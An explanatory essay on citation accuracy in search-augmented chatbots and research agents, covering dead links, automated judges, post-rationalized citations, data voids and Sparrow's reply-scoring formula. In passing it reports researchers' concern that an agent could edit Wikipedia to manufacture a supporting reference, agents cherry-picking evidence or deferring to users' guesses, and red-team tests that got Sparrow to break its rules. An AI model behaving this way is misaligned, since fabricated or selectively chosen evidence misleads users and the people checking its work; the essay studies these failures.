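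A support test catches claims that the cited page doesn't back up, but it can miss errors that come from an outdated page. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of AI assistants' mistakes, includes an example of each. ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, although the page it cited reported that he had died and that Leo XIV had succeeded him. An auditor comparing the answer with the page would mark the claim as unsupported. Copilot told the CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a CBC article from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, but the answer would pass the test because the article supported it. To catch the error, an auditor would need to know the article's date and the current facts.

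The BBC had run an earlier round of the test on its own. Between the two rounds, the share of answers that BBC journalists rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Gizmodo reported that Copilot's sourcing had improved the most and that Gemini's had not improved at all.

### Research agents and dead links

Deep research agents have more time to find evidence, and they cite far more of it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited these agents alongside search engines that write answers, splitting each answer into statements and recording which of the listed sources supported each one. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Large shares of statements, including many from research agents that cited thoroughly, had no support in any source the system listed. These statements are a more serious problem than misplaced citations, because a user could read every listed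 source and still not find the claim.

The simplest check is whether a link opens. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten models and research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open. The researchers then searched for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that a real page had gone offline, and hallucinated if it had none, meaning that the model had probably made up the address. By this test, 3% to 13% of each system's links were hallucinated.

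The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as hallucinated probably led to real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, but these gaps make the share of invented links look too high.

The right fix for dead links depends on whether the pages ever existed. Of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% were dead, and about two thirds of those had once been real pages, so a fresher search index would help. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead link. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written addresses that didn't come from search results, which a fresher index would not fix.

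The researchers also collected 168,021 links from three newer models by asking them questions that experts had written in 32 fields. Health care and medicine had some of the worst results, with 17.4% of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 failing to open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Patients can't check medical advice against a source they can't open, and these percentages don't include pages that open but don't support the advice.

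Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of links the program classed as dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The program checks only whether a page exists. An agent could replace a dead link with a live page that does not support the statement, so developers should test for support again after links change.

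A page can also change while staying online. If a health service revises its advice a month after the agent cites it, an auditor who opens the link will judge text that the agent never saw. Saving the retrieved text with the date is safer. The auditor can use the saved copy to judge whether the agent reported its source accurately, and the live page to judge whether a user can still check the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents often keep a record of their actions without recording which source supports which claim. An auditor with only a log of searches and page visits has to match sources to claims afterwards.

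### Automated judges

Checking every citation by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues' raters took about four minutes per answer, but Google's deep research agent averaged 113 links per question in Rao and colleagues' data. Most developers therefore use a language model as the judge. In a typical system, described in *Cited but Not Verified*, an ordinary program finds each citation in a report and pairs it with the sentence it belongs to. The system then fetches the cited page and scores the pair, so it can check thousands of pages.

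The judge's instructions can change the result as much as the agent does. The precision judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, must mark a citation either relevant, if it supports some key points of the statement, or irrelevant, if it has almost nothing to do with it. All four citations in the flu example would pass under that rule, giving a precision of 100%, compared with 75% under Liu and colleagues' rule. The recall judge is also more lenient, because it does not require a citation for a sentence that summarises claims the agent has already cited. Developers can mean quite different things by "citation precision", so they should publish the judge's instructions with any score.

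People also disagree about whether a citation supports its sentence. When three raters judged the same 250 answers, any two of them agreed about 82% of the time. A developer should not expect an automated judge to agree with one person much more often than a second person would.

Overall agreement can also overstate how good a judge is. If 75% of an agent's citations support their sentences, a judge that approves every citation will be right 75% of the time but miss every bad one. A better check is to have people label a sample of citations, then calculate the share of good citations that the judge accepts and the share of bad ones that it rejects. The sample has to include enough bad citations to make the second figure reliable. It should also come from the agent under test, because a judge that works well on short factual answers may do worse on long reports.

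### Citations that were not the basis of the answer

A citation can pass all these tests even if the agent did not use the page to write its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the agent retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page helped cause the agent to write it. Suppose an agent knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this down, and then looks through its search results for a page that agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. An auditor cannot detect it by reading the answer and the page, because a faithful citation would look the same.

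Researchers tested whether Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite documents, cites the passages it used to produce its answers. The model answered questions using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, usually a name or a title, added it to the end of a different passage and ran the question again. If the model had used the original passage, it should not cite the altered one. It cited the altered passage 57% of the time when that passage was on a relevant topic but previously uncited, and 12% of the time when the passage was random.

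Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. That overstates the finding, because 57% is the share of cases in which the model followed a planted phrase. The summary also omits the 30% to 37% of repeat runs in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. The experiment shows that matching words can cause a citation, but not how many ordinary citations they cause.

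Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then took four words from that answer and added them to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its passages.

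Their measure subtracts the citations that the model would have made anyway:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with planted words − share citing it without them

The subtraction can reverse a result. In one version of the test, the altered passage was one that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited this passage somewhere in every answer before the words were planted, and in 79% to 90% of its answers afterward. The rate fell, although 79% to 90% on its own looks like strong evidence of post-rationalization.

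The main version used passages the model had not cited for the statement. The attributable rate was 9% to 15% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and 3% on a set that used other web pages. These rates can't be used to correct the 57%, because the two studies used different models and counted results differently.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. They found no clear improvement in how faithful the citations were, though the study could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points. Most of the differences from the original model were small enough to be due to chance, and the one clear difference was that one agent did three points worse on the web pages. The study also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had been trained to search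 for themselves. The result still makes sense, because rewarding an agent for its final answer does not penalize it for citing the wrong passage.

In some of these cases, the model may simply have been following its instructions clumsily. It was told to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check a sample by hand to see how often it applied. SelfCite's reward, described earlier, comes closer to testing whether the cited sentences caused the answer, because it depends on how the model behaves without them. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside auditors of commercial agents often lack.

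An unfaithful citation may do no harm to a user who only wants to check a fact, since the page still supports the statement. It matters more to someone trying to find out why an agent gave a wrong answer. If the agent had already generated the claim that antibiotics shorten flu and found the amoxicillin post afterwards, removing the post from the search index will not correct the error. The agent may well repeat the claim and cite a different page.

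## Testing whether cited answers are true more often

Searching the web can correct a mistake an agent would otherwise have made, or it can turn up a page that repeats the mistake. In either case, the agent can score well on whether the pages it cites support its answers, so we need a different kind of test to find out whether search makes those answers true more often.

### A fair comparison

In the ideal test, the same model answers the same questions twice, once with search and once without. A grader who knows the right answers then marks both sets without seeing the citations, because a link may make a false answer look more convincing.

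The test should use the same model with and without search, because developers often retrain a model when they add search, and the retraining could improve its answers by itself. Comparing an agent's cited answers with its own uncited ones is not a fair test. Sparrow, for example, sometimes replied without evidence because all of its search results were poor. Such questions are probably harder than average, so the uncited answers could be wrong more often even if searching made no difference.

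Totals can also hide mistakes that search introduced. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without search and 70 with it. Search may have corrected 10 wrong answers and introduced no new errors, or it may have corrected 25 and introduced 15. A developer has to compare the answers question by question to tell which happened, and the new errors are the most useful to read.

The grader also needs a rule for replies like "I don't know". Counting them as correct gives full marks to an agent that never answers, while counting them as wrong means an agent does best by guessing. The safest approach is to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

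Few published tests meet all these conditions, and the early ones fall well short.

### Two early systems on common misconceptions

OpenAI and DeepMind both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Each answer gets two marks, one for being true and one for being informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative.

The best version of WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. GPT-3, its base model, did worse on both measures at every size and with both prompts that Nakano and colleagues tried. With one prompt, the largest GPT-3 model replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. Those replies all counted as true, but WebGPT, which almost always tried to answer, still gave true answers more often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror,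 GPT-3 with the other prompt answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself.

The comparison isn't perfect. People graded WebGPT while a program graded GPT-3, although the program's grades for GPT-3 models closely track people's. OpenAI had also trained WebGPT on human demonstrations and ratings, so search was not the only difference between the two models.

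Menick and colleagues got a very different result with GopherCite. They had the same answers graded in two ways. In their usual test, raters judged whether an answer was plausible and supported. In the second, raters saw only the answer and TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and informative.

| Share of answers that were | Gopher, prompted, without search | GopherCite |
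|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | – | 59.3% |
| True | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| True and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

GopherCite gave true answers less often than Gopher, entirely because it gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. These made up almost 10% of Gopher's answers and 0.2% of GopherCite's. The two systems gave answers that were both true and informative about equally often. Search and training had made the model attempt an answer more often, but had not made it better at answering correctly.

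GopherCite's results are more worrying. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% of its answers were true. So even if every true answer was also supported and plausible, at least 36.9% of all its answers were supported, plausible and false.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about a society that bans books. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible, although their instructions ruled out answers they knew to be false and their comments suggest they noticed the problem. The examples used to train the raters had not covered slogans or fiction, and each quotation matched its answer.

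Few web pages explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so GopherCite had little to quote in support of the true answer. It did better with misconceptions common enough that people have published rebuttals. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, it correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%.

### Why the results differed

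Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT avoided many misconceptions because Bing had already filtered the search results and OpenAI had told its demonstrators and raters to look for trustworthy references. Menick and colleagues took no steps of their own against unreliable pages. They used Google, which also ranks its results, so the instructions are probably the more important difference.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because WebGPT still relied on some very poor sources. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect it made such mistakes because they had trained it mostly on ordinary Reddit questions, so TruthfulQA's trick questions were unfamiliar.

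GopherCite made its mistakes about Red Bull and firemen because it failed to recognise what kind of text it was quoting. Unreliable sources don't explain these mistakes either. The page about Red Bull gave the slogan correctly and the summary of the novel was accurate, so GopherCite could have made the same mistakes if DeepMind had restricted it to a respected encyclopedia.

The systems differed in other ways that could have affected the results. WebGPT wrote a paragraph from several pages, which gave it room to explain that "wings" comes from an advertisement, whereas GopherCite could use only one quotation. WebGPT's best version also chose from 64 candidate answers, compared with 16 for GopherCite on this test, and the two companies used different graders. To measure the effect of source reliability alone, OpenAI would have had to train a second WebGPT with raters who ignored reliability.

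### How source reliability limits accuracy

Some simple arithmetic shows why a system can have good support scores and still give many false answers. Let *s* be the share of answers that their sources support, *r* the share of those supported answers that are true, and *u* the share of unsupported answers that are true. Then

share of answers that are true = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

Suppose that sources support 78% of an agent's answers, as they did for Sparrow, and that its unsupported answers are true half the time. The other numbers in this example are invented. If the sources are right 90% of the time, the agent's answers are true 81% of the time (0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.5). If the sources are right only 60% of the time, that figure falls to 58%. The agent would score 78% on a test of support in both cases.

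The equation also shows when improving support is worthwhile. Raising it from 78% to 100% increases the share of true answers from 81% to 90% for the agent with good sources, but only from 58% to 60% for the agent with poor ones, which is a small gain for a lot of work. If the sources were right less than half the time, better support would make the answers true less often.

The better a model is without search, the more accurate its sources have to be for search to help, at least for questions it could already answer. If the model gets 70% of these questions right from memory, its sources have to be right about 76% of the time for it to do equally well with search. If it gets 80% right from memory, its sources have to be right about 88% of the time.

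The value of *r* depends on which questions people ask and which passages the agent picks. If training has taught the agent to pick passages that sound convincing, its sources may be right less often than a random page from the same search results.

### Sparrow with and without search

Glaese and colleagues ran a small check of how often Sparrow was right. Raters asked any factual questions they liked in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted version of its base model, Chinchilla, that could not search. Some of the researchers who had built Sparrow then looked up the facts themselves and rated the replies on a five-point scale from false to true, ignoring any evidence that came with them. They left out replies that contained no factual claims and those they were unsure about.

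Around 80% of Sparrow's replies were true or mostly true, and it did better than the prompted model. This is weak evidence that search helped, because Sparrow had also been through reinforcement learning and chose the best of eight candidate replies. Either could have made its answers more accurate. The researchers also graded their own system, and the two sets of conversations contained different questions. Glaese and colleagues warn that it is not hard to find questions Sparrow gets wrong.

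A second experiment came closer to the ideal. Glaese and colleagues gave Sparrow and prompted Chinchilla trivia questions from TriviaQA, both with and without evidence from the web. A program checked whether each response contained the correct answer. The questions were grouped by the gender, country or occupation of the people they mentioned, and evidence improved accuracy in every group. Because each model was tested both ways, differences in training cannot explain the improvement.

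The scoring method may exaggerate the benefit. Sparrow often copied text from its search results, and a long copied passage could include the correct answer by luck, even if the reply got the question wrong. Search engines can also find pages that print a quiz question with its answer, which is why Glaese and colleagues didn't let Sparrow use search on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

Evidence did not improve accuracy on Quiz Bowl, a set of undergraduate-level academic questions, and may have slightly reduced it. The questions tend to be long, with several clues leading to one answer, so they probably make poor search queries. The set was also fairly small, with 2,216 questions, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about particular groups.

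Search also led Sparrow to make new kinds of mistakes. When asked for the most fast-paced sport, it found a table that gave swimming a speed rating of 7.88 out of 10, and reported this as 7.88 seconds per 100 metres. When the user asked whether someone had really swum 100 metres in that time, Sparrow replied that many people had.

### Six chatbots on the day's news

The clearest recent evidence comes from questions about events after a model's training. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. A language model wrote five-option multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on six regional BBC services, which publish in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. There were 2,100 questions in all, and the chatbots could search the web.

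| Chatbot | Correct answers | Responses with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

The chatbots that gave links most often were not reliably the most accurate. GPT-5 included a link in almost every response but came fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and came third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between linking and accuracy, but a user can't judge a chatbot's accuracy by how often it gives links.

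Suzgun and colleagues then turned off search and repeated the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service. Accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, as it went from making about one mistake in each day's 25 questions to making about 12. GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 percentage points. This is close to the ideal test because the models and questions stayed the same and the marking ignored the citations.

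Without search, the models averaged roughly 57%, which looks surprisingly high for news they had never seen. Random guessing would give 20%, and a model that knows the background to a story can often rule out some of the options. If a model knew some answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would need to know about 46% of the answers to score 57%.

Real users don't supply five answer options. On a single day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked questions with and without the options, with search on in both cases. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. The chatbots ranked in the same order, so the test is still useful for comparing them, but the figures above 90% are too optimistic for ordinary conversation. Removing the options would presumably also lower a model's accuracy without search, so search might help just as much.

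The test also treats the BBC article as correct. One Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language shipping sources gave 10% to 12%. The test marked a chatbot wrong for using the higher figure, though the sources may have been counting different things. In another case, the article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles. The usual figure, 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles), matched a different option. Some of the recorded errors are therefore disagreements with one article, and a few of those answers may be right.

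Most of the errors came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 errors by cause, and these two problems accounted for 71.5%. The chatbot had found the right source but misread it in only 3.3% of cases. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large enough that better searching would probably improve accuracy more than better reading.

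### Obscure facts and specialist questions

Search also helps with old but obscure facts, which a model may have seen only once or twice in training. It helps little with questions the model already answers well. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% even without search on LongFact, a test whose topics are mostly well covered on the web. Short factual questions have also become too easy for systems that can search. With search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong.

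Fan and colleagues therefore built a harder test from 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge looked up the sources, including the full text of papers. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from about 60% without search to about 30% with it, the lowest of any system they tested.

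Halving the hallucination rate is a large improvement, but the test mainly measures whether sources support the claims. Outside the programming questions, a claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or if the source does not contain what the model attributed to it. The test can therefore fail a true claim because its reference is bad, or pass a false one because the source contains the same error. Without search, the model has to recall references from memory, so some of the improvement may come from better references rather than truer claims. The programming questions come closer to testing truth, because the judge checks whether the software packages and functions in the answer exist.

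Even so, 30% is a high rate for a system that can open the page it cites. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The mistake is easy to miss because the paper exists and is on the right subject.

Errors also became more common in later turns because models built on their earlier false claims. A developer who tests a dialogue agent only on single questions will miss this increase.

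### Questions on which search can hurt

People often misremember what they read and ask about something that did not happen. To test how chatbots answer such questions, Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in questions from the US and Canada service and added "Insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article attributed the 53% figure to the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that chose 53% was marked wrong.

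The four chatbots in this test had scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions from the same service. They did much worse when each answered 100 altered questions.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | False detail noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Claude often identified the false detail but still chose a wrong option, so identifying the detail and choosing the right answer are partly separate skills. In a conversation, this would still be more useful than GPT-5's typical response, because the user would at least learn that something was wrong with the question.

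These questions were designed to trip chatbots up, so the scores don't show how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. Some of the mistakes are also fairly mild, since a user who credits the 53% figure to the wrong organisation still has the right figure. Suzgun and colleagues did not report results for the same questions with search turned off, so they show that search doesn't protect a chatbot from false assumptions, but not that it makes the problem worse.

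*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence of harm, because it compares models with and without search on questions that have no answer. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The harm was greatest when a question left out necessary context, as in "Who won the election?" with no country or year. A search will return pages about some election, and the model may answer from them when it might otherwise have asked which election the user meant.

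Search also helps less when it returns pages on a related subject that don't fit the question. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. They could write fluent Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages with different figures. For GPT-5, turning on search improved accuracy in Hindi by only 15 percentage points. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages than a user in India would get.

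Misleading pages are most dangerous when the model would have been right without them. From training alone, a current model would probably answer correctly that antibiotics do not treat flu. If it searches anyway and relies on the post by the man who took leftover amoxicillin, it replaces a true answer with a false one. To avoid this, the model has to favour its training over the page. But doing so caused 8% of the errors on the news questions, where chatbots sometimes rejected a correct page in favour of their training.

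## Why weak evidence wins a citation

DeepMind gave Sparrow 23 rules of conduct, such as not offering financial advice and not making threats. To test 18 of them, Glaese and colleagues showed participants one rule at a time and asked them to try to make Sparrow break it in conversation, then record whether it had. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. Training had greatly reduced violations of most rules, but it brought no improvement for the five rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (small, often unintended slights against members of a group).

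Glaese and colleagues suggest three possible causes. First, Sparrow often found convincing search results to support answers about medicine or money, and even stereotyped opinions, and the researchers "do not block forums". Second, they had collected less training data for all five rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being. Third, many of the people whose choices trained the preference reward model had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked replies that broke them without realising it.

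The remark about forums is a hypothesis that only partly fits the results. Search results could explain the medical advice and the stereotypes, because the web has plenty of both. They don't explain the insults very well, because an agent can insult someone without using a web page. If convincing pages about money had undone the training, we would also expect the rule against financial advice to be among the five, but it isn't. The shortage of training data applies to all five rules, so it is the simplest explanation. The raters' ignorance of the rules may have mattered most for medical and legal advice, because someone who asks a medical question usually prefers an answer to a refusal. To separate these causes, researchers could repeat the test with forums removed from the search results and count the violations of each rule.

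The violation rates also don't measure how often Sparrow relied on weak evidence, since Sparrow would break the rule against medical advice even by passing on sound advice from a health service. Still, the suggestion about forums is plausible, because the formula that chose Sparrow's replies could pick a convincing answer even if it broke a rule.

### How an average hides a broken rule

Sparrow drafted eight replies and showed the user the one with the highest score:

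score = 1 / (1 + e^(*m* − *p*)) × (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p* is the preference reward model's score for the reply, and *m* is the model's average score for a set of held-out replies. The first factor, a sigmoid, turns the difference between them into a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an average reply. Each *r* is the estimated probability that Sparrow has followed one of the *n* rules, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

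Suppose Sparrow is choosing between an answer that relies on a forum post and an average answer with no faults. The inputs below are invented.

| | Answer backed by a forum post | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score, relative to the average | +2 | 0 |
| First factor | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Rule scores | 22 at 0.98, one at 0.3 | 23 at 0.98 |
| Second factor | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Final score | 0.82 | 0.49 |

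The rule model gives the forum-backed answer a 70% chance of breaking a rule, but that answer still wins easily. The formula takes the 23rd root of the product, so any single rule has little effect, and the low rule score reduces the final score by only about 5%. For the average answer to win, the rule score would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.000002. If the formula used the lowest rule score instead of the mean, the forum-backed answer would get 0.26 and lose.

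Sparrow's reinforcement learning also averaged over the rules, but with an ordinary mean. In the example, one bad rule score would lower that mean from 0.98 to 0.95. The effect on training may have been larger than this suggests, because the researchers rescaled the rule and preference rewards by their usual spread before adding them.

An answer gets a two-point lead only if the preference model scores it well, and Glaese and colleagues report that this model gave lower scores to replies with low-quality evidence. A post full of spelling mistakes and abuse would therefore probably not have been cited. The danger comes from weak posts that the model does not mark down, and it learned to identify weak evidence from its raters' judgements.

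### What raters find convincing

Sparrow's raters counted a reply as supported if the evidence convinced them that it was correct. A forum post by a man who took leftover amoxicillin for flu might convince many of them. He describes what he took and when he felt better, and expresses no doubt. A health service's page may say only that antibiotics do not work against viruses, without describing any patient's experience.

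OpenAI tried to prevent this with WebGPT by giving raters instructions for judging a source's trustworthiness. Nakano and colleagues found them difficult to write and did not expect everyone to agree with them. They also concluded that WebGPT had not learned much of the nuance in the instructions, which fits the very poor sources it sometimes quoted.

Even a rater with good judgement sees only the evidence the agent quotes, which gives the agent an incentive to cherry-pick. Nakano and colleagues warned about this and saw early signs of it in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions.

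Nakano and colleagues also considered that if WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened this behaviour if the model had ever done it by chance. The researchers thought the risk from WebGPT was very low because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but that restriction does not apply to an agent that can post on websites.

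Developers can now collect preferences from ordinary users as well as paid raters. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a public website where people talk to two anonymous agents side by side and see the citations in each answer. They can vote for one agent, for a tie or for "both are bad" at any point. Users can therefore vote without opening any links, and a vote does not record whether the sources influenced it. A developer who trained a reward model on these votes would have the same difficulty as OpenAI, with less control over how people judge.

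### When only one page answers the question

Raters and reward models can choose only among the answers an agent drafts, and a search sometimes finds just one page on the subject. In May 2024, Google gave everyone in the United States access to AI Overviews, which are short answers written by a language model and shown with search results. Users soon found strange answers. One reporter got the answer that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because of their minerals, and Fortune (2024) reported that this advice apparently came from a satirical article in the *Onion*.

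Google explained what had happened in its blog post *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few pages discussed the question seriously. Google calls this a data void, a subject with little high-quality material on the web. A company that makes geological software had republished the satirical article on its website, and the Overview linked to that page. Google describes the Overview as faithful to the page, so the citation would pass a test of whether the source supports the answer.

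Data voids are common where the true answer is too obvious for anyone to publish, as with GopherCite's question about Red Bull. Forums are likely to fill many of these gaps, since people use them to ask odd questions that no journalist or doctor has written about. This is often useful, as with the rattling dishwasher. The agent has to recognise whether other pages are missing because nobody else knows the answer or because nobody else thought the question worth answering.

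Data voids may also explain some citations that look like the work of a propaganda campaign. Chatbots occasionally cite disinformation websites linked to the Kremlin, and some researchers have blamed Russian efforts to "groom" language models by flooding the web with false stories. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found little evidence for this. It argues that chatbots can cite such sites because credible ones have not covered the subject. The analysis was small, so it does not rule out grooming elsewhere. The two explanations are also compatible, because a propaganda page is most likely to be cited where no credible page competes with it.

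### Jokes read as advice

The best-known mistake in AI Overviews was a suggestion to keep cheese from sliding off pizza by mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (quoted in Fortune). According to Lifehacker, users traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke post on Reddit.

When asked how to get cheese to stick to pizza, Google's system relied on a joke even though the web has many serious pages about making pizza, so a data void does not explain the answer. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* points out that this is an ordinary question, which the older version of Google handled well. Google attributed such answers to "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums, not to a data void, while adding that forums are often a great source of first-hand information.

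A forum joke can be hard to recognise because it imitates real advice. The glue post, for example, addressed the exact problem and gave a remedy. Readers on Reddit can see the username, the replies and the tone of the thread, but an agent may receive only a short passage without them. Lifehacker gives another example, "squat plugs", an old joke on Reddit's exercise forums that a newcomer to weightlifting might not have recognised either.

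Restricting an agent to what it finds on the web does not prevent these mistakes. Google built AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results, and says they therefore generally do not make things up as other language models do. It attributes most of their errors to misread queries, misread pages and a shortage of good information.

Google made more than a dozen changes in response. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and humour, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped. It also limited the use of user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice. This last limit is narrower than blocking forums and fits the problem better, since Google can still cite a forum when the user needs first-hand experience.

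Google also reported that Overviews had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often Overviews are wrong.

### Questions that steer the search

People often include a guess in their question, and an agent may then look for pages that agree with that guess. Nakano and colleagues noticed that the stance of a question seemed to influence WebGPT's answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with recent models on small artificial collections of documents, each with equal amounts of evidence for a right answer and a wrong one. Before the agent searched, the researchers gave it a hypothesis without any supporting evidence.

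A wrong hypothesis reduced accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. Most of the drop came from agents giving the wrong answer rather than becoming more hesitant. Accuracy generally improved when the user suggested the correct answer. Hypotheses the agents came up with themselves had smaller, less consistent effects.

The agents went wrong at different stages. Two versions of GPT-5.6 failed mainly because their searches returned too little of the evidence against the hypothesis. Qwen3-Next tended not to open the contrary pages it found. Claude Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened them but still gave the wrong answer. A better search engine would therefore not help every agent equally.

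The experiment can't show why the agents followed the hypothesis. They may have favoured evidence that confirmed it, trusted the user to know, or tried to please the user. Word matching by the test's search engine could also explain the result, because the two sides in each collection used different vocabulary. An agent that repeated the user's words in its query would get back pages on the user's side, even if it had no preference. Real pages on opposite sides of a question share more vocabulary, so this word-matching effect is probably weaker on the open web.

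It may not disappear, however. Antibiotics don't cure flu, so a health service has little reason to write about how quickly they cure it, and a query in those words may match few reliable pages.

### Passages that match the question

Once an agent has several passages in front of it, a close match with the question can still decide which one it believes. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this with controversial yes-or-no questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to find real web pages on both sides, and took the most relevant passage from each. They then gave a language model one passage for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which answer it chose. A passage's win rate measures how convincing the model finds it:

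win rate = pairings in which the model gives the passage's answer ÷ all pairings with opposing passages

Each passage in the analysis was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was shown in both orders because models can favour whichever passage comes first. For Llama 2, one of the models, the data included 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

For every model except GPT-4, passages that matched the question closely in meaning had clearly higher win rates. Readability made no difference. When Wan and colleagues edited the passages to add an opening sentence saying that the text was about the user's question, the win rate rose substantially, although the sentence added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passages in a more objective tone had no effect or made them less convincing.

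People asked to judge web pages tend to give weight to references and a neutral tone, so Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance. That may be a little harsh, since the models could not look up the added references, and a reference that nobody can check is weak evidence. But relevance doesn't show that a page is true either, so a model that goes mainly by relevance can't tell a good page on a subject from a bad one.

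Forum threads are likely to do well under these conditions. A thread often has a question as its title, in the everyday words another user would type into a chatbot, and the replies answer it directly. A medical guideline may cover the same question in the middle of a long section, in words few patients would use. If the search tool also returns only short fragments, the guideline may look much less relevant than the thread.

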